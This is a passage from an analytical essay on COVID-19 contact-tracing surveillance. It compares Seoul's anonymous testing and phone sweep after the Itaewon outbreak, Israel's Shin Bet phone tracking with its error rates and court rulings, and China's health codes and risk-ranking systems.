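Seoul's city government asked sexual-minority groups how to persuade people to come forward, and they recommended anonymous testing. The city introduced it on 11 May, and the rest of the country followed on 13 May. Clinics asked for a phone number but not a name. Staff checked on the spot that the number worked, and asked for personal details only if the result was positive. The city advertised the testing through LGBT groups as well as the mass media.

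The anonymity was partial, since the authorities could have used Article 76-2 to ask a phone company whose number it was. But under the offer, people did not have to give a name at the counter, and visitors to Itaewon did not have to say whether they had been to a particular club.

### The sweep

On 12 May, the day after anonymous testing began, Seoul's mayor, Park Won-soon, announced a much broader search. The city had obtained a list of 10,905 people whose phones had connected to base stations near the clubs between 24 April and 6 May, and had texted them to ask them to get tested (Jo, *Voluntary Testing Requested for Over 10,000 Users...*). According to Asia Economy's *1700 Additional Visitors Added to Itaewon Club List*, the list came from 17 base stations and the city planned to cross-check it with other records. Good Morning America (2020) adds that the list covered people who had been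 in the area for more than 30 minutes, and that officials also followed up the card transactions of 494 people.

There seems to have been more than one request. Kwon (권, 2025), in *코로나19 팬데믹 동안의 방역정책과 헌법상 기본권의 충돌*, a thesis on pandemic rules and constitutional rights, describes a Constitutional Court case brought by one of the people on such a list. The KDCA asked for the claimant's details on 13 May, a day after the mayor's announcement, and its request covered 8 p.m. on 29 April to 8 a.m. on 5 May. The KDCA passed the data to the city and then destroyed it. The summary of the same case in COVID and Constitutionalism's *South Korea*, part of a collection of pandemic rulings, also gives a minimum stay of 30 minutes. The court upheld the collection of the data in 2024.

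Kang and colleagues report that the city texted 57,536 people who had spent more than 30 minutes near the clubs, in addition to the 5,517 on the visitor list. That is five times the mayor's figure, although their study period, 30 April to 6 May, is about half as long as the mayor's. The later searches must have covered more base stations or counted people differently, but neither the city's paper nor the press reports explain the difference. The 57,536 is probably the better figure for the whole operation, because the city's own staff published it after the event.

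A patient trace shows the movements of one diagnosed person. The Itaewon sweep gave investigators the names and phone numbers of thousands of people, but little about each beyond the fact that they had spent at least half an hour in Itaewon during the holiday. After a week of headlines about gay clubs, that fact was sensitive, and a text message about it could reveal it to anyone else who saw the phone.

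The search was also imprecise, since a phone in the street outside a club, in a flat above it or in a restaurant around the corner could produce the same record as a phone inside. The 30-minute minimum excluded people passing through on a bus, but it kept residents, waiters and anyone who had stopped for dinner. For the request to be lawful, officials had to treat all these people as suspected of infection.

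The police searched for the visitors who had left false details. The Jakarta Post's *South Korea deploys mobile data police to tackle nightlife cluster* (2020) reported that the authorities would send thousands of officers to find nearly 2,000 people. Investigators searched base station records and card payments for them, and the Yongsan police obtained camera footage. By 14 May the Seoul police had given the health authorities phone location data for 1,316 visitors, according to Jeong's *Police Provide Location Data of Over 1,300 People Who Visited Itaewon*.

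### What the testing figures can show

Seoul had done more than 24,000 tests linked to the clubs by about 15 May, according to Asia Economy's *Yongsan-gu, Testing Notice for 10,000 Visitors to Itaewon Clubs*, and 41,612 by 25 May, according to Kang and colleagues. Many people came forward, but these totals cannot show whether anonymity or the text messages sped up testing, because a count of Itaewon tests starts from zero on 6 May and would have risen under any policy.

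The effects of the measures also cannot be separated, because the city and the district introduced so many of them within days of each other. Tests were free, people could stay anonymous, and tens of thousands received texts. The district wrote to 144 embassies to reach foreign visitors. People who failed to take a test after the health authorities contacted them risked a fine of 2 million won. The outbreak was also leading the national news.

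Kang and colleagues counted 1,627 anonymous tests, 3.9% of the total, of which one was positive. Some Korean legal scholars cite Itaewon as proof that a less intrusive measure can help to control an outbreak by encouraging people to come forward. The figures support this only weakly because anonymous testing contributed little directly, but the offer of anonymity may also have reassured people who then gave their names. Daily test counts for those who received a text, those on the visitor list and everyone else might show whether it did, but the city's paper gives only totals.

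It is easier to say how many infections the testing found:

| Group tested in Seoul, to 25 May | Tests | Positive | Tests per infection found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightclub visitors | 35,827 | 67 (0.19%) | 535 |
| Contacts of patients linked to the clubs | 5,785 | 51 (0.88%) | 113 |

Testing "nightclub visitors" found one infection for about every 500 people, compared with one for every fifty or so in ordinary tracing outside the household. Kang and colleagues must have used the label loosely, since the visitor list had only 5,517 names and most of the 35,827 tests were presumably on people who had only been in the area. The infection rate among those people was probably even lower than one in 500, because people inside the clubs had run a greater risk.

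Kang and colleagues divide the 96 infected club visitors found nationwide by the 5,517 visitors on the list to get an infection rate of 1.74%. That rate is right only if all 96 were on the list. If they were, the sweep identified no infected visitor whom the authorities had not already listed, though a text message may have prompted some who had given false phone numbers to get tested. If some were missing from the list, the sweep may have found them, and 1.74% is too high. The paper does not say whether all 96 were listed, so there is no published count of the infections found by the sweep alone, the most intrusive search of the outbreak.

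The outbreak ended. By 25 May there were 246 cases nationwide, 150 of them in people who had caught the virus from someone else in the cluster. In Seoul, investigators followed the infections through six generations, with 67 cases in the first, 32 in the second, 7 in the third and 4 in each of the last three. *Analysis of Superspreading Potential from Transmission Clusters of COVID-19 in South Korea* counts 139 cases in the city over 33 days. Both successful tracing and closing every nightclub in Seoul would produce a decline like this, so the decline alone doesn't show that tracing worked.

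### Entry logs split between two holders

The paper visitor lists had failed so badly that the government replaced them within weeks. An amendment of 4 March already allowed the authorities to order venues to keep such lists, and on 10 June nightclubs, karaoke bars, gyms, restaurants and other premises began using the QR entry log.

The companies that issued the codes and kept the visitors' identities were Naver and Kakao, two large South Korean internet companies, and the phone companies, through a joint app called Pass. The public body that kept the venues and times was the Social Security Information Service, which received each code in encrypted form. The venue's manager collected nothing except the code. (Yoon has the public body storing names and addresses as well, which does not match other descriptions of the split.)

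Such a log at the Itaewon clubs could have given investigators a list of the people who entered each club, with working phone numbers, and left out people who were only nearby. That would have removed most of the case for a base-station sweep. Splitting the data between two holders also protected visitors from prying door staff and from a leak at either holder. It gave no technical protection against the health authorities, who could have the two halves joined. Visitors had to rely on the authorities to follow the rule about when to do so.

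Unlike a phone sweep, which covers one district after an outbreak, the QR log recorded millions of ordinary visits before anyone had fallen ill, in case any later proved relevant. *A Study on Personal Information Protection amid the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that once vaccines were available, the authorities also used the log to check whether visitors were fully vaccinated and to keep unvaccinated people out of high-risk venues.

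## 2020 and 2021: Israel's security-service tracking and its error rates

Seoul texted people who had been near the Itaewon clubs to ask them to get tested, whereas Israel's Health Ministry texted people to tell them to stay at home for 14 days because the Shin Bet, the internal security service, had placed their phone close to a patient's. By early August 2020 the service had identified almost half a million contacts this way. Parliament required regular reports on the programme and the state's auditor examined it, so Israel published much better evidence than South Korea on how often this kind of search finds an infected person.

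### From a patient's name to a stranger's phone

The Health Ministry first asked the Shin Bet for help on 9 March 2020, with a single patient. The service's own legal adviser approved the request, according to Cahane's study of how Israel supervises electronic surveillance, *Israel's SIGINT Oversight Ecosystem* (2021). Two days later the adviser and senior officials in the Attorney General's office agreed that future requests needed a new procedure. The ministry asked about a second patient the next day, and the service's director approved the trace. The state's auditor later found that neither trace had a legal basis. Routine searches began on 17 March under emergency regulations.

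The Supreme Court of Israel's judgment of 26 April 2020, *HCJ 2109/20*, describes how a request worked. The ministry sent the Shin Bet the patient's name, identity number, phone number and date of diagnosis, and the patient received a text saying so. The Shin Bet reconstructed the patient's route over the 14 days before diagnosis and looked for anyone who had been nearby for more than 15 minutes. It then gave the ministry the route and each contact's name, identity number, phone number and date of birth, with the date and place of exposure. The ministry texted the contacts. The Shin Bet did not contact them or help enforce quarantine.

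Most of this ran automatically. Justice Sohlberg, one of the three judges, noted that staff normally opened a file only if the person who received the text disputed it, or as part of a random check. So in most cases nobody looked at a match before the ministry told someone to isolate. In South Korea, investigators made such decisions.

The software traced the patient's route, then had to compare it with everyone else's to find contacts. The Shin Bet could do this because it already had the records. A 2002 law lets the prime minister order telecoms companies to give the service data about communications, though not their content. Cahane, drawing on a newspaper investigation from March 2020, describes a secret database of call records, phone locations and web-browsing histories, known as "the Tool", which the service had built up over nearly two decades.

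The Israeli programme seems to have relied on phones alone, without the card records that Korean tracers found most useful for narrowing a person's location from a neighbourhood to an address. Haleva-Amir (2021), in *The Road (Not) Taken*, says that the tracking also involved a review of credit card data, but this is doubtful. The law that Israel passed in July 2020 allowed the service to process identification details, phone locations and call records, and Haleva-Amir's own list of what the Tool collected does not include card payments. The government's first resolution, in March, referred to "technological data" without defining it, so the use of card records that spring cannot be ruled out, but the court's description of the procedure does not mention them.

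### Why two metres was out of reach

According to *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, the State Comptroller of Israel's report on the programme, the service had to find a patient's movements over the previous 10 to 14 days and everyone who had been within two metres of the patient for at least 15 minutes. The Comptroller concluded that the service's tools could not fully do this.

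How the Tool located phones is secret. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz, in *Evaluating the Efficiency of Contact Tracing Technologies*, say that it relied on GPS, while Haleva-Amir treats GPS and positioning by phone antennas as the same thing. The data came from phone companies, so antennas probably supplied most or all of it. Neither method is accurate to two metres.

Even on the generous assumption that the software could place a phone to within 20 metres, the phone could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square metres. That is a hundred times the area of a circle with a two-metre radius, which covers about 13 square metres. In a busy office or street, nearly everyone in the larger circle would be outside the smaller one. With an error of 200 metres, which is closer to the range of a city antenna, the area would be ten thousand times that of the two-metre circle.

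A position on a map also doesn't show which floor someone is on or whether a wall separates them from another person. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) reports that when the Supreme Court returned to the programme in 2021, judges noted that the Tool had flagged people in different flats, or on different floors, of the same building as close contacts. The 15-minute minimum did not prevent these errors, because neighbours spend whole nights a few metres apart, separated by a wall or floor.

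Some errors did not come from location data. Cahane cites complaints from people who had only spoken to a patient by phone and suggests that call records caused these errors. In April 2020 the judges had learned, in a closed session without the petitioners, that the mechanism required a physical meeting. Kabir (2020), in *Spy Agency's Phone Surveillance Detected a Third of Israel's Covid-19 Cases*, describes a report in which the ministry admitted simpler mistakes. Laboratory errors had led it to send the Shin Bet the details of a few people who were not infected, and mistyped identity numbers had caused the service to track some patients twice.

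### The auditor's figures

The audit covers the period up to 3 August 2020. By then the ministry had sent the Shin Bet the details of 62,219 patients, and the service had examined the contacts of 43,250 of them. Wrong phone numbers probably explain part of the gap, since the auditor advised testing staff to check which phone each person had used over the previous 14 days. The service located 499,577 contacts, of whom 17,719 tested positive.

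| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts per patient examined | 499,577 ÷ 43,250 | 11.55 |
| Positive share of contacts | 17,719 ÷ 499,577 | 3.5% |
| Infected contacts relative to patients forwarded | 17,719 ÷ 62,219 | 28.5% |
| Infected contacts relative to patients examined | 17,719 ÷ 43,250 | 41.0% |

The audit mislabels the 28.5% as a ratio to patients examined, when the calculation shows that it is a ratio to patients forwarded. The number forwarded is the more useful denominator for judging how much of the epidemic the service found, because the ministry was meant to forward every confirmed case. The audit's statement elsewhere that the service located "almost 30%" of verified patients seems to rest on the same calculation.

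The positive share, which Israeli officials called the "signal-noise ratio", is the fraction of flagged contacts who later tested positive. The Shin Bet's share was 3.5%, or one infected person for every 28 flagged contacts. This is higher than the 1.9% that South Korea's tracers found among contacts outside the household in early 2020, but infection was much more common in Israel that summer, so any group of Israelis would have included more infected people.

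Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz count 96,760 confirmed cases from July to early September 2020, or about 1.1% of Israel's roughly nine million people. By this rough comparison, the people whom the Tool flagged tested positive about three times as often as the average resident did over those two months, so the Tool did better than random selection would have. Some of the difference is probably geographic, because people whose phones were near a patient's often lived in the same hard-hit town and may have caught the virus from someone else there.

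The number of contacts per patient also seems to have risen once people could move around again. According to the ministry report that Kabir describes, by 10 May the Shin Bet had supplied information on 11,889 patients and the ministry had sent 80,072 texts, fewer than seven per patient. Most of those patients fell ill while Israelis were largely confined to their homes. The comparison with 11.55 is inexact, because the ministry did not text every contact the Shin Bet located.

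### Phones against interviews

The audit found that 3.5% of the contacts identified by phone tracking tested positive. In the same period, about 24% of those identified by questioning patients did. The auditor concluded that interviews were considerably more effective, and the two percentages became the standard evidence against the programme. The true difference in accuracy was probably a good deal smaller than the almost sevenfold gap between the two figures.

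Patients name their families first, and family members are the contacts most likely to be infected. By 10 May, interviews had identified 4,688 cases, most of them close relatives of a patient, and the Tool alone had identified 4,089. If half of the contacts named in interviews lived with the patient, and 40% of that half were infected compared with 8% of the others, the infection rate would be 24% overall but only 8% outside the home. This split is invented, since the audit does not break down the 24% by household, but it illustrates how household contacts could account for most of the gap between the rates for interviews and the Tool.

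In September 2020 the Shin Bet told the auditor that the share of people flagged by phone tracking who tested positive had risen to about 4.6%. The Health Ministry, after adjusting for family members and duplicate contacts, put the share at 7.3% for the period since July. The 24% figure for interviews appears to include family members, so it is still not directly comparable with the 7.3%.

Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz report that only 20.7% of people who received a quarantine text were tested. If 3.5% of all contacts tested positive and about a fifth were tested, roughly 17% of those tested had the virus. The true infected share must lie between 3.5%, if none of the untested people was infected, and 17%, if they were infected as often as those tested. It was probably nearer the lower end, because people with symptoms are more likely to seek a test. If a call from a tracer persuaded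 more people to get tested than an automatic text did, that would also have widened the apparent gap.

A better comparison comes from the period between July and early September 2020, for which Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz give the number of people sent into quarantine by each method:

| How the authorities identified the contact | People told to quarantine |
|---|---|
| Phone tracking alone | 486,622 |
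| Interview alone | 226,027 |
| Both | 69,620 |
| Another source | 196,229 |

Phone tracking alone identified 25,432 of the 96,760 confirmed cases in those months (26%), or about one case for every 19 people it sent into quarantine. No matching count exists for interviews alone, but over the whole epidemic up to then, phone tracking alone had found 30.9% of cases and interviews alone had found 31.2%. If interviews alone also found about 25,000 cases that summer, they found one for every nine people quarantined.

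On this estimate, phone tracking sent about twice as many people into quarantine per infection found as interviews did. That supports the two researchers' view that phone tracking was less accurate, but the difference is much smaller than a factor of seven. Interviews also found more family members.

### Not infected, or never in contact

Haleva-Amir writes that hundreds of thousands of people entered "false quarantine", and the number is sometimes put at almost 400,000. Such totals tend to combine real contacts who escaped infection, such as a person who sat beside a patient for 20 minutes, with people who were never contacts, such as a person whose phone was in the flat upstairs. Any rule that quarantines contacts will mostly confine people in the first group.

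About 482,000 of the contacts in the audit had not tested positive. This does not show how many of them had been nowhere near a patient. The main evidence on that question comes from appeals, and the published percentages vary widely:

| Account | Share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz, early July 2020 | 17% to 24% | Phone-based quarantine orders, judging by successful appeals |
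| Verfassungsblog, on the 2021 ruling | About 40% | Messages found to be unjustified on examination |
| Haleva-Amir, 2 to 15 July 2020 | 58% | Appeals that ended a quarantine |
| Cahane, citing the privacy regulator | Over 63% | Appeals granted |

The last two rates cannot be applied to everyone who received a text, because the people who appealed had some reason to think the text was wrong. In the first half of July, 34,000 people called the ministry's hotline after getting a text, and 86% of them appealed. Of those who appealed, about 17,000 won their release, 18% received a clear refusal, and the rest were still waiting or had been passed to someone else.

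A successful appeal does not prove there was a mistake, because the ministry could ask the Shin Bet to check its data again but had no easy way to test a caller's claim to have been home alone. Some people with good grounds for an appeal may also have given up. In the spring there was at first no appeal procedure, and when one opened, callers overwhelmed the hotline. Anyone who appealed under the July law had to stay isolated until the decision came.

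Haleva-Amir gives the largest figure, reporting that the ministry sent 645,000 texts based on phone tracking between July and September 2020 and that only half of the recipients remained in quarantine after appeals. That would mean about 320,000 releases in three months, so almost 400,000 over the life of the programme is a believable count of people released early, but there is much weaker support for it as a count of people who had never been near a patient. Haleva-Amir adds that 13.5% "of them" had the virus. If "them" means those who stayed in quarantine, that is just under 7% of everyone texted, close to the ministry's 7.3%.

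### What the tracking added

The defenders' best argument is that phone tracking found people whom patients could not name. It located almost 30% of all verified patients, and the Shin Bet estimated that it located 40% to 60% of those who were not related to another patient. If that estimate is right, it is stronger evidence for the tracking than the overall figure, because interviewers could easily find patients' relatives without it. But the audit reports the Shin Bet's estimate without endorsing it.

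The ministry was less careful in its early claims. In May it told parliament that the Tool had led to the early detection of a third of all verified cases. The 4,089 cases found by phone location alone were only a quarter of the 16,587 patients the ministry had asked about by then. To reach a third, the ministry must either have counted people whom interviews had also found or left out patients for whom the Shin Bet supplied nothing.

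Interviews also had serious weaknesses. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Investigations to Break the Covid-19 Infection Chains* (2021), a follow-up audit, found that interviews started 5 to 12 hours after a positive result, against a target of two. Interviewers were supposed to find at least ten contacts per patient, but in October 2020 they did so in 5% of cases. The share of interviews that produced no contacts fell from 11% in mid-September to 1% by the end of November. Interviewers could no longer keep up when new cases passed 3,000 a day, and at the January peak they completed 89% of investigations instead of at least 95%.

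Of 598,207 people confirmed as infected by 27 January 2021, interviews or phone tracking had flagged fewer than half (48%) as contacts beforehand.

In April 2020 the government told the Supreme Court that it had looked for other ways to trace contacts. It said that private companies' products were inadequate, that large international companies had not agreed to help, and that the police were far less capable than the Shin Bet. With cases rising, the ministry no longer thought it practical to interview every patient. This position was reasonable in March, when the Shin Bet could start within days, sooner than new interviewers could.

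The argument weakened over the summer. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz say that the government held back investment in interviewers and testing because it had the Tool. They also treat the second wave, which led to a national lockdown in September, as proof that the Tool had failed. The wave might have been worse without it, but their point about investment is strong. By November Israel had about 3,000 interviewers. As of December, phone tracking alone accounted for 7% of case detection, according to Lincoln Daily News (2021), compared with 26% in the summer.

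Part of that fall may be because the authorities were using the Tool less. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance* says that the service's involvement had dropped from 40–60% to 10%. Still, the fall suggests that more interviewers could have found many of the people whom only phone tracking had found in July and August. The follow-up audit recommended that the ministry and the Shin Bet analyse the results of both methods, including how the infection rate affected each. Nobody seems to have done this analysis properly in the programme's first year.

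### The 2020 ruling: a matter for parliament

In March 2020, Israel had a caretaker government, and a newly elected parliament, the Knesset, was about to replace the outgoing one. The law on the Shin Bet allows the government to give it tasks outside its normal work if the Knesset's intelligence subcommittee agrees. The subcommittee refused to approve the tracking without a proper discussion, and the outgoing Knesset's term ended before the subcommittee decided. The government then issued emergency regulations, which needed no vote.

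On 19 March the Supreme Court limited the tracking to patients with a positive test and ordered it to stop within days unless the new Knesset set up committees to oversee it. The Knesset set them up, and on 31 March the new subcommittee approved a government decision that allowed the tracking until 30 April.

The petitioners were the lawyer Shachar Ben Meir, two civil-rights organisations, an alliance of parties in the Knesset and the journalists' union. They accepted that the tracking had a proper purpose and was rationally connected to it. The government accepted that the tracking seriously invaded privacy. The remaining issues were the last two parts of the proportionality test, whether a less intrusive method would work and whether the benefit justified the harm.

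The court ruled on who had the power to authorise the tracking and did not decide either point. Court President Hayut held that the law's phrase "essential national security interests" could include an epidemic, but only one that posed a severe and imminent danger. "Imminent" meant that there was no time to develop a more suitable alternative before the harm occurred. COVID-19 met this test in March, but the argument from urgency weakened as the tracking continued, and by late April the Knesset had had several weeks to debate the tracking. A measure that infringed the basic rights of the whole population needed a law. The government could continue after 30 April only if it began to legislate, in which case the existing decision could remain in force for a few more weeks.

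In remarks on privacy that were not part of the ruling, Hayut said that using tools designed for enemies against people who meant the state no harm "might cause any lover of democracy to lose sleep". Hayut also criticised the secrecy and the lack of consent, and told the government to keep looking for a voluntary alternative. Sohlberg agreed with the result but thought the loss of privacy tolerable in a crisis that threatened lives, when people's location data were already widely shared.

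Journalists won a separate arrangement, under which the ministry had to ask an infected journalist for consent before sending any details to the Shin Bet. A journalist who refused had 24 hours to seek a court order, and in the meantime would have an ordinary interview and promise to warn any sources. Sohlberg dissented on this point because he thought the delay could leave exposed people without a warning, while the risk to sources was remote.

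### The July law and the limits of oversight

The first round of tracking ended on 8 June, and the second began on 1 July, as infections rose again. The Knesset passed a stopgap law for 21 days and then, on 20 July, a fuller temporary one. Under this law the government could authorise the tracking for up to 21 days at a time, but only if the Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defence Committee approved and there was no suitable alternative. The law also created a right of appeal, required weekly reports and obliged the Health Ministry to offer the public a voluntary contact-tracing technology.

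The ministry already had such an app, HaMagen ("the Shield"), which compared a phone's own location history with patients' routes. It had about 900,000 users in early August 2020, but more people had removed it (74,000) than downloaded it (71,600) the previous week. Haleva-Amir argues that the government never seriously promoted it, because the Tool was available.

The safeguards in the law did little to restrain the government. The Privacy Protection Authority, Israel's data-protection regulator, had submitted seven opinions by December 2020 and consistently opposed the tracking, but it had no veto. Verfassungsblog describes the 21-day renewals as effectively automatic. In November the outside experts the Knesset had invited to its hearings announced a boycott, complaining that members hardly let them speak.

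The State Comptroller's first audit appeared in October 2020. The Comptroller credited the Shin Bet with storing the data on separate servers, limiting access to a few staff and making random quality checks, but also found four incidents in which the service had broken its rules or procedures in ways that could affect people's privacy. Cahane's summary of the audit mentions several incidents of improper data handling, presumably the same ones. The Knesset withheld parts of the audit on national-security grounds.

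### The 2021 ruling and the end of the programme

The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) challenged the July law on 24 September 2020 on behalf of three other organisations, according to ACRI (2021). Seven judges of the Supreme Court of Israel first heard the case, *בג"ץ 6732/20* (HCJ 6732/20, 2021), in October. In November they ordered the government to explain why it should not restrict the tracking to patients who refused to cooperate with interviewers, and they heard the case again in January 2021.

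On 1 March 2021 the court imposed that restriction by six votes to one. It left the law in force but faulted how the government had used it. Verfassungsblog explains that Hayut considered the repeated authorisations too sweeping, because the government had no clear criteria for them and had ignored the growth of the interview system, the possibility of a civilian alternative and the vaccination campaign. Other judges in the majority stressed the Tool's inaccuracy. Sohlberg, who dissented, also criticised how broadly the government had applied its powers. According to Michigan Public (2021), the court said human tracers were more effective than phone tracking.

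The new limit took effect on 14 March. Accounts differ on whether it was meant to be temporary. *The legality of using surveillance technology*, a summary by Israel's mission in Geneva, describes it as applying only until the government set specific rules. According to Verfassungsblog, the government had to set criteria and could in any case use the Tool only when a patient refused to provide information.

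Very little of the programme was left. The follow-up audit counted about 4,500 uncooperative patients among 720,000 confirmed cases between September 2020 and mid-April 2021, or one in 160. The ministry had referred only one of those patients to the police. On 29 March 2021 the Foreign Affairs and Defence Committee declined for the first time to renew the authorisation, and the law expired on 6 July. In late November 2021 the government revived the tracking to look for carriers of the Omicron variant, using emergency regulations as it had in March 2020, and ended it within days.

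## 2020 to 2026: ranking people and cases by risk, from China's health codes to hospital records

Israel's Health Ministry sent the same quarantine order to everyone the Shin Bet flagged, whether the person had shared an office with a patient or slept in the flat above. Risk ranking is meant to distinguish between such people. China's National Health Commission asked local governments for something like this on 4 February 2020, when it told them to use big data to "track, screen priority (cases)" and forecast the epidemic. Dawn reported that month that the commission had also urged them to link the police, transport and other departments and to share train, flight, communication and medical data.

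Officials were then looking for about five million people who had left Wuhan, the centre of the outbreak, around the Lunar New Year. In Nanjing they searched travel data and sent police to take the temperature of a man who had told nobody about his trip to Wuhan. One neighbourhood committee in Beijing used flight and train data to follow the recent journeys of people in about 2,400 households. These searches showed only whether a person had been somewhere with an outbreak, and most of the tracking still needed a lot of manual work.

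### Police, transport and hospital records in one system

In March 2020 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a collection of projects that used AI against the epidemic. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated part of it. In its introduction, CSET calls most of the examples benign but says a few, including the tracking of suspected patients' phones, raise troubling questions about privacy and human rights. Many of the entries read like advertisements, and they give the number of people processed more often than the number of infections found.

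The first example in CAICT's *Example Applications of Digital Health Technology for Epidemic Prevention and Control* (2020) comes from Xiamen, a port city in south-east China. Investigators there had been getting information about patients' contacts separately from the police, the public transport company and the ride-hailing company Didi, and comparing it by hand. The city's health data centre built a system that combined this information with records from hospital fever clinics.

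The system was meant to help investigators find close contacts and to give city leaders statistics that no longer had to be compiled by hand. It would also tell neighbourhood workers, who each look after a small block of homes, which fever patients a doctor had told to stay at home. The city also wanted data on purchases of cold and fever medicine, the closest that any of these projects came to payment records. CAICT lists all this as problems that the system addressed, which is good evidence of which data the city wanted to connect but weak evidence of how well each connection worked.

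In Guangzhou, the local branch of the phone company China Unicom used phone data to screen people for visits to Hubei, Wuhan's province, or to the city of Wenzhou, and for contact with suspected cases. Voice robots made by the company Wuzhu then called the people on the resulting list, which gave them a chance to correct the data. A second check confirmed their answers.

Another company, 4Paradigm, offered to replace fixed rules with machine learning. It said that the usual rule was to check who had been in the same area at the same time as a confirmed or suspected patient, and that its own model covered more people and identified high-risk ones more accurately. CAICT reports that the system was in use "on the front lines" but names no city and gives no figures. A third company, Airdoc, assessed more than 2,000 textile workers in a day, using retinal scans, body temperature and data on their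 recent behaviour. One worker said that the check had reassured her family. There is no record of whether it identified anyone with COVID-19.

### Two hundred tests for a thousand contacts

Ranking contacts by risk can help tracers find more infections with the same number of tests. Suppose tracers have a list of 1,000 contacts, of whom 50 are infected, and can test only 200. If they choose at random, they will find about 200 × 50/1,000 = 10 infections. If software ranks the contacts by, say, how long each spent with the patient, and the top 200 include 30 infected people, testing those 200 will find 30 infections instead of about 10.

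| | Random choice | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Infections found | 10 | 30 |
| Tests per infection found | 20 | 6.7 |
| Infected people left untested | 40 | 20 |
| Infection rate among the 800 untested | 5% | 2.5% |

The ranking triples the number of infected people found but still misses 20. How much harm this does depends on what officials do next. If they test the other 800 as soon as they have more kits, the ranking only determines who is tested first. If they tell the 800 that they are not infected, 20 infected people will go back to work. If they quarantine the top 200 without testing them, they will confine 170 healthy people.

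Phone location is a poor basis for ranking people by risk. *The use of mobile phone data to inform analysis of COVID-19 pandemic* notes that phone records cannot distinguish a high risk of transmission from a low one. *An Automated Contact Tracing Approach for Controlling Covid-19 Spread* nevertheless proposes a simple ranking. Phone companies would list every phone that had been within a given distance of an infected person's phone over the previous seven days, and the authorities would tell people who appeared on the list several times to isolate or get tested. Repeated exposure raises the risk of infection, but the rule would also pick out people who merely live nearby.

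Past testing can also distort a ranking, and the distortion may not show in the totals. Suppose the 1,000 contacts live in two districts of equal size, with 500 contacts and 25 infections in each. In earlier weeks the authorities tested 400 people in the east and 100 in the west, perhaps because the hospital is in the east, and 5% were positive in both. Their files therefore contain 20 eastern cases and 5 western ones. Software that learns from these files and treats untested people as healthy will score people in the east four times as high as people in the west.

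If officials divide the 200 tests in that proportion, 160 tests in the east will find 8 infections and 40 in the west will find 2. Random testing would also find 10, so nobody has an obvious reason to suspect a fault. But an infected person in the west was only a quarter as likely to be found as one in the east. The new results again show four times as many cases in the east, which seems to confirm the scores, and the software learns from these results in the next round.

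Comparing positive rates instead of case counts would expose the error here, since both districts had a rate of 5%. This comparison would not work if one district had tested only people with symptoms and the other had tested anyone who asked. Testing some people at random, whatever their score, is a more reliable check. In the example where the ranking finds 30 infections, using 20 of the 200 tests this way would find about two fewer at worst. Over several weeks, the results would show how many infected people the software was ranking near the bottom.

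### Health codes

China's health codes allowed or restricted people's movement according to their estimated risk. Cities introduced them from February 2020 as QR codes that people showed on their phones at places like stations, offices and housing compounds. Green generally meant free movement, red meant quarantine, typically for 14 days in early 2020, and yellow meant a shorter isolation or a further test. In Xiamen, a green code allowed its holder to travel across the city, according to China Daily (2020).

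People supplied some of the information themselves. In some Beijing neighbourhoods, residents scanned a QR code to open forms that asked for a phone number, a home-town address and a flight number or licence plate, Dawn reported. One form also asked whether the person had recently been to Hubei or met anyone from there. Officials could compare these answers with records they already had. Since early in the epidemic, phone companies had been producing reports of the cities each customer had visited, according to TechNode (2020).

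*Application of Big Data Technology for COVID-19 Prevention and Control in China* lists base station records, which needed police authorisation, among the data that helped the response. It also lists mobile payment accounts, which are tied to the user's identity card. Payments may therefore have affected some people's health code colours, but the paper does not show that they did.

Rules then assigned the colour. Broadly, people who matched a list of patients or close contacts got red, those who had recently stayed in an affected area got yellow or red, and everyone else got green. The details varied between cities and changed whenever officials updated the list of affected areas.

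Small changes in these rules could change a person's colour code. For example, the phone of a passenger on the coastal railway from Shanghai to Xiamen might connect to an antenna in Wenzhou while the train is stopped there. If any connection in Wenzhou counts, the passenger gets the same colour as someone who spent a fortnight there. If only stays of four hours or more count, the passenger keeps a green code, but so does someone who got off for a two-hour lunch with an infected cousin.

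Authorities later tracked movements within cities as well. In June 2020, officials in Beijing's Daxing district used phone location to find people who had visited the Xinfadi food market, where a new outbreak had begun. The search was a base-station sweep much like the one in Itaewon a month earlier. TechNode had not previously seen phone data used to track people inside a Chinese city.

Ma, in *Police in China's Chengdu city use big data to trace potential contacts*, describes a larger search, in which the authorities in Chengdu used the phone signals of 20 million residents to identify at least 82,000 potential contacts, or about one person in 240, and texted them to report. Being flagged this way could be enough to turn a person's health code yellow.

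People could see their colour but not the record or the calculation that had produced it. Local governments announced broad categories, such as recent arrivals from an affected area, but did not show how they had matched a particular person to one. Some cities let people complain through a hotline or the app, asking the authorities responsible for the colour to review it. The train passenger would have had trouble contesting the colour, because the code did not show that Wenzhou was the reason for it. South Korean investigators, by contrast, reviewed a patient's route with the patient before marking it as final.

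Outsiders could not check the system either. China seems to have published nothing comparable to the Israeli audit, so there is no figure for the share of people with red or yellow codes who tested positive. Because the rules were not public, it was also easier for officials to set a colour for reasons unrelated to disease. In 2022, they gave red codes to bank customers who planned to protest.

*Precise Control and Integrated Management of Public Health Emergencies* says the health codes and the monitoring systems around them contributed substantially to China's COVID-19 response. This may well be right, but the codes' separate effect is very hard to estimate because they were used alongside travel bans, mass testing and neighbourhood checks.

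Where cases were few, officials sometimes checked everyone linked to a patient instead of ranking people by risk. The National Health Commission's *Shanghai quick to contain coronavirus outbreak* (2021) reports 18 local cases in the city in early 2021 and more than 55,000 linked people, whom the authorities screened and, where necessary, quarantined. The screening found at most about one infection per 3,000 people, compared with one per 535 tests among Itaewon's nightclub visitors. But Shanghai avoided testing its general population, and the outbreak stayed small.

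### An experiment with 7.5 million phones

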